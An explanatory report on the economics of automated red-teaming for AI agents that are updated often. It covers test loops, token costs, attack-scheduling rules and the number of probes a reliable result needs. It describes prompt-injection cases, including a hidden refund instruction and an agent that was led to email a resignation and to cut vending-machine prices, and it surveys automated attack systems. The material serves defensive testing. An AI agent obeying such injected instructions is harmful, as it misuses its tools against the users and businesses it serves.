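# The economics of continuous automated red-teaming for AI agents that are updated often

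## Why agents are tested again after each change

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as email, a web browser, program code or a database. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, defines such a system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools and some discretion over how to use them. The notice covers only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and excludes ordinary chatbots.

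Red-teaming is an authorised attack on a system to find its failures before someone else does. In automated red-teaming, software writes, sends and scores the attacks, usually with a second AI model doing the writing. The target is the model together with its prompt (the operator's standing instructions), its tools, its permissions and the data it can reach. All of these parts change often, and a change to any of them can invalidate earlier test results. Companies therefore test the same agent repeatedly and pay for each test.

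### What a red team looks for

A shop's agent might read customers' email, look up their orders and issue refunds of up to $50 without approval. A red team could test it with prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads to change what it does. For example, a customer's email might contain a hidden line, disguised as a note from the accounts department, that tells the agent to refund an order that does not qualify. The team might also try to make the agent reveal another customer's address (a data leak), refund one order twice (tool misuse), or make a promise the shop has forbidden (a forbidden output). Prompt injection is a method of attack and the other three are kinds of harm, so a single attack often fits two categories.

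Prompt injection works because current agents combine the developer's trusted instructions and a stranger's email into one input without firmly separating them. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treats this as a new form of a very old computer security problem. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case in which the company's automated attacker planted an email in a test inbox used by its own browser agent. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

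According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a red team for a model looks for a prompt that draws out harmful text, while a red team for an agent looks for a sequence of inputs that draws out a harmful action. Testing an agent takes much more equipment. To test a model that only answers, a tester needs a prompt, a reply and a verdict on the reply. To test an agent that issues refunds, the tester needs a fake inbox, a fake order database, a refund tool that moves no money, and a log of everything the agent did. One probe (a single attack request) may set off many model and tool calls, and the agent's last message can be polite and correct even when it has already issued a refund it shouldn't have. For that reason, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) judge the record of tool actions as well as the final answer in *CART*, a testing framework from Microsoft Research.

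### The automated loop

CART's cycle has seven steps, which reduce to five without much loss. For the refund agent they would run like this:

1. Choose a goal, such as a refund on an order that is past its return date.
2. Write an attack. The attacking model gets a description of the target, the goal and the results of earlier rounds, sometimes with a known attack from a public collection as a starting point, and drafts an email.
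3. Run the target. The agent works through the fake inbox while the test software records each reply and tool call.
4. Score the result. A judge, which may be a model or a simple program, decides whether the probe succeeded. A program can check the fake ledger for a refund; a rude or misleading reply needs a model or a person to assess it.
5. Revise or store. After a failure, the attacking model reads what happened and tries another approach. After a success, the software saves the probe and its record.

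An adaptive attack changes in response to how its target behaves. The company can rerun its suite of saved probes on each release. A regression test is a rerun that checks whether a change has brought back a known failure.

Much of the engineering goes into the first step, because the number of rounds is limited. CART begins with a sweep across all its risk categories. It then keeps an average risk score for each category and devotes a set share of later rounds to those that have scored worst. Its selection rule, Thompson sampling, favours categories that have produced failures but still tests uncertain ones. The loop can run as a short check on every code change or as a long review before a release, so its length depends on the budget. OpenAI's attacker for Atlas adds an inner loop, in which it sends a draft attack to a simulator, reads the simulated agent's reasoning and actions, and revises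 the draft several times before producing a final version. This finds better attacks, but each one can take several runs of the target.

The failure rate from such a loop is easy to misread. Zhang and colleagues point out that their search deliberately concentrates on weak spots, so its results describe what the search found, not how often the agent would fail in ordinary use. They also found that AI judges mostly agreed on whether a probe had succeeded, but agreed less on how serious the failure was.

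### What can change between two tests

| Change | In the refund agent | Why the old result may not hold |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The shop moves to its supplier's latest release | The new model may fall for attacks that the old one ignored |
| Edited prompt | Someone adds a line asking for faster, friendlier replies | The line may weaken a rule about checking eligibility |
| New tool | The agent can now change delivery addresses | A hidden instruction can redirect parcels as well as money |
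| Wider permissions | The refund limit rises from $50 to $500 | The same successful attack does ten times the damage |
| New data | The agent starts to read attachments | Attackers have another place to hide instructions |
| Silent supplier change | The model behind an unchanged name behaves differently | Nobody at the shop knows that a new test is due |

Companies that sell continuous testing publish similar lists of reasons to retest. Akto's *Continuous AI Security Testing for AI Agents* covers prompt edits, model swaps, new tools, poisoned memory and permissions that pile up. Giskard's *Continuous AI Red Teaming* adds changes in a company's documents and in the news. The reasoning is sound, but both firms profit from frequent testing and neither page offers measurements.

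Most existing measurements concern new models, and they show that a newer model is not reliably safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared predecessors and successors in nine model families on the same 40 agent scenarios. The rate of violations fell in five families and rose in four, though only two of the increases, in Grok and GPT, exceeded sampling error. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that attack success against Google's open models rose by 14.7 percentage points in the third generation and fell by 21.3 in the fourth.

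In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models with requests for harmful content. The attacks succeeded in 5.76% of attempts against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, a point release. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, so the direction of the change from Fable 5 is more reliable than its size. The studies of Gemma and Anthropic models tested them without tools, so the results are relevant to agents only because every agent inherits its model's weaknesses.

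Silent changes are harder to measure, since an outsider sees only the model's name and its replies. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) separates changes to the model from changes to the system around it, such as prompts, filters, tool access and the routing of requests. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine model providers and found none that lets an outsider confirm that the model being served is the one described in the published safety tests. DeepSeek used one model name for ten documented releases in nineteen months.

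In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve models) for unannounced changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint a tiny request and checked whether the probabilities for the first word fragment of the reply had shifted. They detected 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints, most of them at companies that host models rather than at the labs that train them. The method detects new hardware as readily as new model weights, so some of the 37 changes may not have affected security. Prompts can also change without notice. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which an altered prompt for xAI's Grok reached users of X.

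A deployer, meaning an organisation that runs an agent in its own business or product, can partly protect itself by asking for a fixed, dated version of the model. Only five of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied document how to do this. Providers also retire old versions, so a fixed version only postpones the next test.

### Why a pass describes one version

Rerunning the old suite of attacks is the obvious way to save money on retesting, but it can only find failures that someone has found before. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, as a minimum, that every new deployment pass all the stored attacks before release. An experiment by CAISI shows how much a rerun can miss.

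CAISI staff tested an agent in AgentDojo, a public test framework in which an agent carries out ordinary office, travel and banking tasks while reading planted instructions. The agent ran on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than the previous version. The strongest of those attacks succeeded in 11% of scenarios. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on one set of tasks and measuring them on another. The best new attack succeeded in 81%. A company that had only rerun its old test suite would have recorded a large improvement in security. The model dates from October 2024, and later models are harder to hijack but still vulnerable. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a contest in which more than 400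 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, with at least one attack succeeding against every model.

A proper retest reruns the stored suite and searches for new attacks on the new version. Companies will be tempted to skip the search, though it probably does not need to follow every edit. Abraham and Bucknall propose full re-evaluation only when a change shifts what a model can do or what it refuses, and only disclosure when a provider alters a prompt, a filter or a tool. Akto suggests a focused regression suite for each change and a broader scan before each weekly release. Neither proposal comes with evidence on how many failures the lighter check would miss.

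### From crowdworkers to trained attackers

Early red-teaming of language models relied on people. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic recruited 324 US crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and collected 38,961 attacks. About 50 of the workers produced some 80% of them. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier attempt at DeepMind to automate the work. One model wrote half a million questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive. When the researchers trained the attacking model to provoke more failures, its success rate passed 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Because of this kind of repetition, later systems such as CART force their attackers to vary their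 attacks. Perez and colleagues offered the method as a complement to manual testing and warned that people might have to check the classifier's results.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained against defending models and then used to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. In one trial, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order. Smaller organisations can use free tools such as Microsoft's PyRIT, which they can set to run whenever a model or an application changes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) notes that PyRIT does not run agents or their tools, so users have to build simulated tools, such as a fake inbox or refund system, themselves.

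### Who pays, and for what

The lab tests its model before release. A platform, which hosts models or sells software for building agents, may add its own filters and settings, and these need testing too. The deployer tests the finished agent. Outside evaluators, such as CAISI or a hired security firm, test on behalf of the public or a client. But six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

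None of these parties can do all the testing for the others. A lab has never seen the shop's refund rules, and Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, argue that a supplier's evaluation cannot anticipate what each application requires. They want deployers to set their own pass marks and block any update that misses them. The deployer therefore pays for much of the testing after an update, even though the lab decides when to update.

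Testing has four costs. The first is the cost of the computing power and skill needed to find attacks that work. For GPT-Red, OpenAI used as much computing power as in some of its largest post-training runs (the training that follows a model's initial training on text). Several users can share this cost if attacks that work on one target also work on others. CAISI reports that some families of attack in the competition did so, and that attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones.

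Every attack costs money because it uses the target, its tools and a judge. Franco dropped one of his planned campaigns against Fable 5.1 because of the cost, after his credit ran out.

Human work includes building the test environment, choosing goals, fixing what breaks, and triaging reported failures by deciding which are real and which matter. Before CAISI could run its hijacking experiment, its technical staff spent several days repairing and extending AgentDojo, a framework that was already free to use.

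Testing takes time as well as money, and Chishti and colleagues note that organisations must weigh repeated testing against the speed of deployment. While the shop tests a new version, customers go without the improvement, and any security hole the update would close stays open. If the supplier makes a change without notice, the shop can't choose to test first, because the new version is already answering customers' email.

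## What an automated test run costs

AI companies charge for their models by the token, a fragment of a word, and they charge for the text a model reads as well as the text it writes. The cost of a test run is roughly:

**cost = (probes × tokens per probe × price per token) + attacker + judge + infrastructure**

The part in brackets is the cost of running the target. When a red team sends the shop's refund agent an email with a hidden instruction, the agent reads its standing prompt, the email and some order records, then writes its tool calls and a reply. All of that counts towards the tokens per probe. Most agents also send the whole conversation back to the model after each tool call, so the red team can be charged for the same text several times in a single probe, usually at a discount. The attacker and the judge usually add their own token costs, and infrastructure covers the fake inbox,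 the servers and any paid service the agent calls.

The number of probes is also a product:

**probes = attack categories × tests per category × delivery methods**

A category is a kind of failure, such as revealing another customer's address. A test is one specific request, in this case for an address, and a delivery method is a way of presenting that request, such as openly or in disguise. Three categories, with ten tests per category and four delivery methods for each test, make 120 probes. A fifth delivery method would add 30 more.

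### A worked example

The software company Netguru tried automated red-teaming on Omega, its own AI sales agent, using Promptfoo, a free testing tool. Netguru's *AI Security Testing Costs Overview* gives figures for nine sets of attack categories, most from published security checklists or regulations. One set is based on the Top 10 list of risks for language models from OWASP, a software security organisation. Promptfoo turns that list into 30 categories and 12,600 probes, which take 2 hours 38 minutes to run and cost about $630.

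| Checklist | Categories | Full run | Reduced run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 15 | 6,300 probes, about $315 | 1,227 probes, about $61 |
| NIST | 19 | 7,980 probes, about $400 | 1,615 probes, about $80 |
| OWASP LLM Top 10 | 30 | 12,600 probes, about $630 | 2,550 probes, about $127 |
| OWASP GenAI Red Team | 59 | 24,780 probes, about $1,239 | none given |

Netguru estimated these dollar figures by assuming 5,000 tokens per probe and $10 per million tokens, which comes to five cents a probe. At that rate, the 12,600 probes for the OWASP Top 10 would use 63 million tokens and cost $630. The run times may be estimates too. Every full run has exactly 420 probes per category and proceeds at about 80 probes a minute, which is suspiciously regular for an agent that calls outside services.

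For the reduced runs, Netguru cut the settings to five tests per category and three delivery methods. With 30 categories, that should make 450 probes, but Netguru lists 2,550, probably because some delivery methods turn one test into many probes. Anyone who budgets by multiplying these settings could underestimate the number of probes by a factor of nearly six.

The smaller run saves about $500, but Netguru warns that it lowers statistical confidence, may leave some categories only partly explored and requires more manual review. As a compromise, Netguru suggests running a few tests in every category and then spending the rest of the budget on the categories that score worst.

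The total moves in proportion to each assumption:

| Tokens per probe | Price per million tokens | 12,600 probes | 2,550 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | $10 | $315 | $64 |
| 5,000 | $10 | $630 | $127 |
| 5,000 | $2 | $126 | $26 |
| 20,000 | $10 | $2,520 | $510 |
| 50,000 | $10 | $6,300 | $1,275 |
| 50,000 | $2 | $1,260 | $255 |

Published token counts give some idea of which row to believe. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, an automated attacker that builds a library of attacks against agents. While it built the library, its targets processed about 8.5 million tokens in at most 1,600 attempts, or at least 5,300 tokens per attempt, so Netguru's figure of 5,000 tokens looks reasonable for short tasks. Netguru's price of $10 looks high, because the PIMiner targets, a mix of cheap and expensive models, cost about $20 in all, or $2.30 per million tokens.

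Long tasks can cost more. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran AI agents on 39 hacking challenges, three times each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made about 21 tool calls per run, and its 117 runs cost $42.47, or 36 cents each. At that rate, 12,600 probes would cost more than $4,500. A sales agent answering one message will rarely need that many tool calls, but a coding agent might.

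### The attacker, the judge and the infrastructure

Running the attacking model can cost more than running the target. PIMiner's attacking model read and wrote about 80 million tokens, nine times as many as its targets, and Wang and colleagues put the cost at about $115. The attacker uses so many tokens because it rereads its notes and the record of earlier failures before each new attempt, so every extra line in the notes adds to the cost of each later attempt. Wang and colleagues added a step that selects only the relevant notes, which shortened the attacker's input by 43% with one attacking model and by 61% with another. The success rate within ten attempts fell by about one point with the first model and rose by more than seven points with the second.

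Judges can cost more than attackers. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) used three models from different companies to score every attack, and counted a success when at least two agreed. The judges accounted for 54% to 72% of the spending. If three equally priced judges make up 60% of a bill, dropping two of them would cut the total by 40%.

Better instructions for the judges can also save money, because every false alarm takes someone's time. Gautam and colleagues compared their judges with human labels on 1,100 examples. After they rewrote the scoring instructions, the share of reported successes that matched the human labels rose from an average of 67% to 91% across three datasets. When a program can do the judging, as with the refund agent's fake ledger, this cost almost disappears.

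Infrastructure costs depend heavily on which services are real. In a second experiment, Kassianik and colleagues let agents investigate security incidents with paid look-up tools. A web search cost half a cent, and a record of a domain's past owners cost $1.29. One such search for each of Netguru's 12,600 probes would add $63 to the run, and one ownership record for each would add more than $16,000. Testers avoid these charges by using mock services, and Netguru's published commands switch Omega to them. Kassianik and colleagues left out servers, storage and analysts' time, so their totals cover only part of the formula.

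### Finding attacks and reusing them

Searching for new attacks costs far more than rerunning stored ones. The best example is AutoRISE, a system that Gautam and colleagues built at Microsoft. A coding agent edits the program that generates the attacks, runs it for five minutes and keeps the edit if the score improves. The first search, against four moderately defended models, cost $41.07 and produced 579 successful attacks, at about 7 cents each. The second, against two better-defended models, cost $74.78 and produced 258, at about 29 cents each. Together the searches cost $115.85 in API fees and took about 15 hours.

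Gautam and colleagues then kept 200 attacks from each search as a fixed suite. Testing one more model costs $1 to $3. If a company spreads the $116 over ten further models and pays $2 for each test, the average is about $13.60 per model. Over a hundred models, it is about $3.16.

The reused suites are also weaker tests. In the first suite, 88% of attacks succeeded on GPT-4.1-mini but only 3% on GPT-5.2. In the second, 8.5% succeeded on GPT-5.2. Success was also partly luck. An attack that had worked on GPT-5.4 worked again only about 29% of the time, which is one reason to repeat trials. As in CAISI's hijacking experiment, a low success rate from an old suite may only mean that the attacks are out of date.

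Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTICRED*, report a much higher cost for discovery. In their method, a language model designs complete attack systems, tests them and builds on the best design in each generation. Ten generations cost an estimated $500 to $1,000. Almost all of that pays for three GPUs, the chips that run AI models, for 120 hours each at Amazon's 2025 cloud rates. API fees came to about $10. Yuan and colleagues call the estimate an upper bound because other people could use the same machines at the same time.

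AgenticRed produces a system that writes fresh attacks, so using it on a new target costs far more than replaying a stored suite. Yuan and colleagues tried two of the evolved systems on seven newer models. The first succeeded on 85% of attack goals on average but needed 324 queries per success, while the second succeeded on 70% and needed 49. Against Claude Sonnet 3.5, the first needed 957 queries per success for a 60% success rate and the second needed 55 for 54%, so most buyers would choose the second.

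PIMiner's library would have cost about $147 to build without a subscription. The $20 figure that makes it look like the cheapest of the group covers only the API fees for running the targets. The attacker and two helper models ran on a flat-rate subscription to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and Wang and colleagues price that use at about $127. Using the library, PIMiner made up to ten attempts per scenario on 21 test scenarios. It succeeded in 62% of them against GPT-5.1, 43% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% against Claude Opus 4.5. For comparison, Wang and colleagues say that training an attacking model by trial and error can take 10,000 queries and cost more than $100 in target fees for a model such as GPT-5. A trained attacker may also work poorly on the next target.

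Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, measured the GPU time used per attack attempt. Their attacker, AutoPI, needs no preparation and works through a published catalogue of attack techniques. Against a small open model on their own machines, it used 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt, including the target's computation. Three rival attackers used between 2.9 and 14.5 GPU-seconds per attempt, including a share of any earlier training. PIMiner used the most because its attacker writes about ten thousand tokens per attempt.

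However, a tool that needs little computing time per attempt may still need a lot per success. On the 949 scenarios of AgentDojo, the test framework that CAISI also used, AutoPI's broadest strategy broke 43% of scenarios within 529 attempts each. It used about 96 GPU-hours, or about 14 GPU-minutes per broken scenario. A rival called Climbing the Hill, which its developers had trained in advance, broke 87% within 100 attempts each. It needed about 5 GPU-minutes per broken scenario, or at least 10 with its training included. AutoPI found a greater variety of weaknesses, with successes covering 31 of the 34 techniques in the catalogue, against 21 for Climbing the Hill. A company could sensibly choose Climbing the Hill to measure how often its agent breaks and AutoPI to find more of the ways it breaks.

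Well-defended targets cost more to test. Damianakis and Psounis also tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on 97 scenarios. A single stock attack succeeded in four of them, while AutoPI's broadest strategy made about 44,500 calls to the model and succeeded in six. At the five cents per probe that Netguru assumes, those calls would cost more than $2,200, and most of that would go toward breaking two more scenarios than the stock attack did. The GPU figures exclude this cost because Anthropic ran the model and charged for it separately.

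### Why the figures are not comparable

| System | Reported cost | What it covers | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRISE | $115.85 | API fees for two searches | Chat models |
| AgenticRed | $500 to $1,000 | Estimated GPU rent and about $10 in API fees for one search | Small open chat models |
| PIMiner | About $20 | Estimated API fees for the targets; about $127 of subscription use left out | Agents with tools |
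| AutoPI | 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt | Computing time for attacker and target, without idle time | Agents with tools |

Only the AutoRISE figure is close to a total that someone was charged. AgenticRed's is computing time converted at a cloud provider's prices, PIMiner's depends on whether the tester already has a subscription, and AutoPI's has no price. AgenticRed's cost works out to between $1.40 and $2.80 for each of its 360 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, an AutoPI attempt would cost about a thirtieth of a cent, but that is for attacking a small model on hardware the tester already has running. It has little bearing on what a company would pay to attack a commercial agent.

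The targets also differ. AutoRISE and AgenticRed send a prompt to a chat model and judge the answer. PIMiner and AutoPI run an agent through a task with tools, which takes more tokens, although a program can often check the result. Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. A 43% success rate could come from ten attempts per scenario (PIMiner against Sonnet 4.5) or 529 (AutoPI against the small open model).

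Giving each attacker the same number of attempts would not make the comparison fair either. Damianakis and Psounis note that 100 AutoPI attempts can take less computing time than 10 by PIMiner. In their main comparison, they therefore gave each attacker the same total computing time, including training, and let the number of attempts vary. Few other studies do this. None of the figures includes the researchers' time or the price of a commercial testing service.

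### Choosing which stored attack to try next

A company with a large suite can also save money by trying the most promising attacks first. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tests several ways of doing this with a library of 30 attack methods. For each harmful request, the software orders the attacks and tries them one at a time until one succeeds or five have failed.

The simplest rule sorts the attacks by their past success rates. It costs nothing to run, but the order stays fixed even if the target changes.

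A second rule, Thompson sampling, learns as it goes. (CART uses the same method to choose risk categories.) Each attack has a count of successes, α, and a count of failures, β. If p is the attack's past success rate, the counts start at:

α = 5p + 1 and β = 5(1 − p) + 1

For each new request, the software draws a random number for every attack from that attack's beta distribution, whose average is α/(α + β), and tries the attacks from the highest number down. Each success adds one to the attack's α, and each failure adds one to its β. An attack that used to work 60% of the time starts with α = 4 and β = 3. Three failures in a row lower its average from 57% to 40%, so it tends to be tried later. Attacks with few trials have widely scattered draws, so they are still sometimes tried early.

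Under the third rule, a language model ranks the attacks based on the request, a short description of each attack and of the target, and the past success rates. A fourth rule adjusts that ranking with results from earlier requests. For example, an attack with six failures and no successes drops by about two places.

On GPT-5.2 without extra defences, the four rules performed as follows:

| Rule | Success on first attempt | Success within five | Attack tokens per request | Ranking tokens per request |
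|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past success rates | 36% | 77% | 3,535 | 0 |
| Model ranking | 39% | 79% | 3,357 | 11,885 |
| Thompson sampling | 43% | 78% | 2,426 | 0 |
| Model ranking with feedback | 44% | 80% | 2,446 | 11,885 |

Thompson sampling cut attack tokens by 31% without reducing attack success. Model ranking with feedback saved about as many, but the ranking itself used almost 12,000 tokens. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which made up about 90% of the ranking input. But the remaining 10%, about 1,200 tokens, still exceeds the 1,100 saved on attacks. If both models have the same price per token, the ranking costs more than it saves here.

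Model ranking with feedback is easier to justify when the target's defences change. With a safety filter called LlamaGuard in front of GPT-5.2, sorting attacks by past success rates succeeded on only 19% of requests within five attempts, because attacks that used to work no longer did. Model ranking with feedback reached 35% and used 19% fewer attack tokens. Thompson sampling reached 25%.

The token savings from Thompson sampling varied across other models. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it used 40% fewer attack tokens, but the success rate on the first attempt fell from 92% to 86%. On Google's Gemma 4, it used 10% fewer, and the success rate within five attempts fell from 90% to 87%.

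The biggest gain came from keeping records of past success rates. Without them, the first rule amounts to a random order, and its success rate within five attempts on GPT-5.2 fell from 77% to 19%. A company that stores its attacks but not their results loses most of this benefit.

All these tests used chat models. Each wasted attempt costs more with an agent, so good ordering should save more money, though the study did not measure this. Stopping at the first success is enough to show that a target can be broken, but a regression test has to run every stored attack whose result matters.

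### Cheaper tokens and longer tasks

AI is getting cheaper very fast. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A summary of the report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives the example of a PhD-level science test. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on it for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a roughly 725-fold fall according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026).

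Testing costs will probably fall more slowly than the costs Roodman measured. If they fell at the same rate, Netguru's $630 run would cost about $48 after a year and less than $4 after two. But Roodman measured the cost of a fixed level of performance, and much of the saving comes from switching to a newer, cheaper model that does equally well. A red team can't switch its target this way, because it has to test the model that customers will use. If the shop moves to the best available model at every release, its price per token may hardly fall. The team can choose cheaper attackers and judges, but better-defended targets also take more work to break, as AutoRISE's second search showed.

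Agents can also use up the savings by doing more per task, so a low price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a finished task. A probe that grows from 5,000 tokens to 65,000 cancels out a 13-fold fall in the price per token. In the hacking challenges that Kassianik and colleagues set, DeepSeek v4 Flash, a low-priced open model, made an average of 145 tool calls per run, seven times as many as GPT-5.5. It cost more per solved challenge ($1.45 against $1.16) and solved fewer of them. GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in Roodman and Bye's example, cost $1.31 per solved challenge, partly because it refused some of the tasks.

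A spending limit on each run helps control costs. When Kassianik and colleagues recalculated DeepSeek's results with a limit of 80 cents instead of $2.10, its cost per solved challenge fell to $1.03, though its success rate dropped from 86% to 76%. In the incident investigations, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised DeepSeek's score by less than one percentage point. Red teams could set such limits for both attacker and target, as long as they count a run that hits the limit as unfinished rather than a pass.

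Cheaper AI may also lead companies to buy more of it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, notes that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is rising sharply even as prices fall. This is weak evidence about testing because it concerns coding, but red teams face the same temptation, since 529 attempts per scenario begins to look reasonable when each one costs almost nothing. Even then, the best models can be too expensive to test. Damianakis and Psounis did not test Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 because running four attackers for hundreds of attempts per scenario would have exceeded their budget.

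## How many trials a trustworthy result needs

Suppose the shop's refund agent obeys a hidden instruction in one attack out of 100. A red team that sends it 50 probes has about a 60% chance of seeing no failures and reporting a clean result. Safer agents fail less often, so finding a failure takes more probes and testing costs more, even when the price per probe stays the same.

### Seeing a rare failure once

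Let p be the chance that the agent fails on any one probe. If the probes are independent, the chance that it survives n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, that number has to fall to 0.05, which gives:

**n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)**

| Failure rate | Probes needed | Cost at 5 cents a probe | Cost at 81 cents a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $1.45 | $23 |
| 1% | 299 | $15 | $242 |
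| 0.1% | 2,995 | $150 | $2,426 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $1,498 | $24,264 |

The five-cent figure is Netguru's assumption. Claude Opus 4.8 cost 81 cents per run in the hacking challenges that Kassianik and colleagues set, which is a more realistic price for an agent with long tasks. They ran each of the 39 challenges three times, which is enough to estimate an average across all of them. On any single challenge, though, an outcome must have at least a 63% chance of happening in each run to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in three runs.

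The same formula also shows that a run of n probes without a failure puts the failure rate below roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean probes ($15), the shop can say that its agent probably fails less than 1% of the time on probes like these, though it can't rule out failures entirely.

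A perfect score on Netguru's run of 12,600 probes would put the overall failure rate below 0.024%. But each category has only 420 probes, so the limit for any one category, such as leaked addresses, is 0.7%. In the reduced run, with about 85 probes per category, the limit is 3.5%. A company that worries about one kind of failure should therefore spend more of its budget testing for it.

### Telling two releases apart

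After an update, the shop mostly wants to know whether the agent has become worse. This takes many more probes, because both failure rates are uncertain. If the old release fails at rate p₁ and the new one at p₂, the usual approximation is:

**n per release = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%. For rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 probes per release.

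| Old rate | New rate | Probes per release | Cost per release at 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 197 | $10 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,316 | $116 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,747 | $387 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,508 | $1,175 |

Every row except the third describes a doubling of the failure rate, and detecting that doubling takes roughly ten times as many probes each time the starting failure rate falls tenfold. If the shop has no comparable results for the old release, it has to test both releases, which doubles the number of probes. With only 300 probes per release, it would detect a rise from 1% to 2% about one time in six.

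Sending the same probes to both releases can reduce the number of probes needed. The comparison then uses only the probes on which the releases differ, which removes the variation between easy and hard attacks. In the best case, where every attack that beats the old release also beats the new one, about 800 probes are enough to distinguish a 1% attack success rate from a 2% rate. If the two releases' results are independent, using the same probes doesn't reduce the number needed.

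Regression tests of known attacks need repeats too, because a company that replays each stored attack once will sometimes record a weakness as fixed when it isn't. AutoRISE's attacks on GPT-5.4 worked again only about 29% of the time. At that rate, nine replays of an attack give a 95% chance of at least one success, so a suite of 200 attacks needs 1,800 probes, which cost $90.

### Stopping a run early

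Running a fixed number of probes is wasteful when the result becomes clear early. Sequential testing reassesses the evidence after every probe and stops once it is strong enough to support a conclusion. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the classic version, the sequential probability ratio test, during the Second World War.

Say the shop accepts a failure rate of 1% and wants to block any release that fails 2% of the time. It keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each failure adds ln(0.02/0.01), or 0.693, and each pass subtracts ln(0.99/0.98), or about 0.0102. The shop blocks the release if the score reaches 2.77 and accepts it if the score falls to −1.56. With these limits, it wrongly blocks about 5% of releases that fail 1% of the time and correctly blocks about 80% of those that fail 2% of the time.

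A run without failures ends after 154 probes and costs $7.70. It takes about 68 passes to offset each failure. By Wald's approximations, a run averages about 430 probes ($22) if the true failure rate is 1% and 490 ($24) if it is 2%. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 790 ($40). All of these are far below 2,300 because the shop is comparing one release with a fixed limit and looking only for a worse result. Comparing the release with its predecessor would take more probes, because the predecessor's failure rate is itself an estimate.

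The shop has to choose the stopping rule in advance. If it uses a test designed for a fixed number of probes but checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first "significant" difference, its risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. The score can also drift for a long time without reaching a stopping point when a release's true rate is between 1% and 2%, so a sensible plan includes a maximum number of probes.

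### Probes that resemble one another

All these formulas treat each probe as a separate piece of evidence. Automated attackers tend to produce variations on a theme, and ten rewordings of one request tell the shop much less than ten different requests. If probes come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of r, the effective number of probes is:

**effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]**

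If 300 probes come from 30 requests, each reworded ten times, and results for the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the probes carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. A run with no failures would then put the failure rate below about 5.5%, rather than the 1% we would get by treating all 300 as independent. The shop paid $15 for the 300 probes, but 55 independent ones would have cost less than $3.

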